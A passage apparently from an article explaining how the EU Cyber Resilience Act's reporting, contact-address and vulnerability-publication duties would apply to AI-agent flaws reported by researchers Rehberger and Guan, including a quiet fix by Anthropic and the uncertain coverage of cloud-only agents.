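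Most of the flaws that Rehberger and Guan reported would not have triggered the Act's reporting duty, which applies only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw. Rehberger and Guan demonstrated their attacks under controlled conditions. The duty also does not require a maker to answer a researcher's email.

That changes on 11 December 2027, when most of the Act's other requirements take effect. Makers will then need a contact address for reports and a coordinated disclosure policy, and they must publish information about the vulnerabilities they have fixed. A quiet fix like Anthropic's would be hard to reconcile with the publication requirement if the product falls under the Act. Agents offered only as online services may not be covered, because the Act applies to software products and the remote processing they depend on, but not to every standalone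 cloud service.
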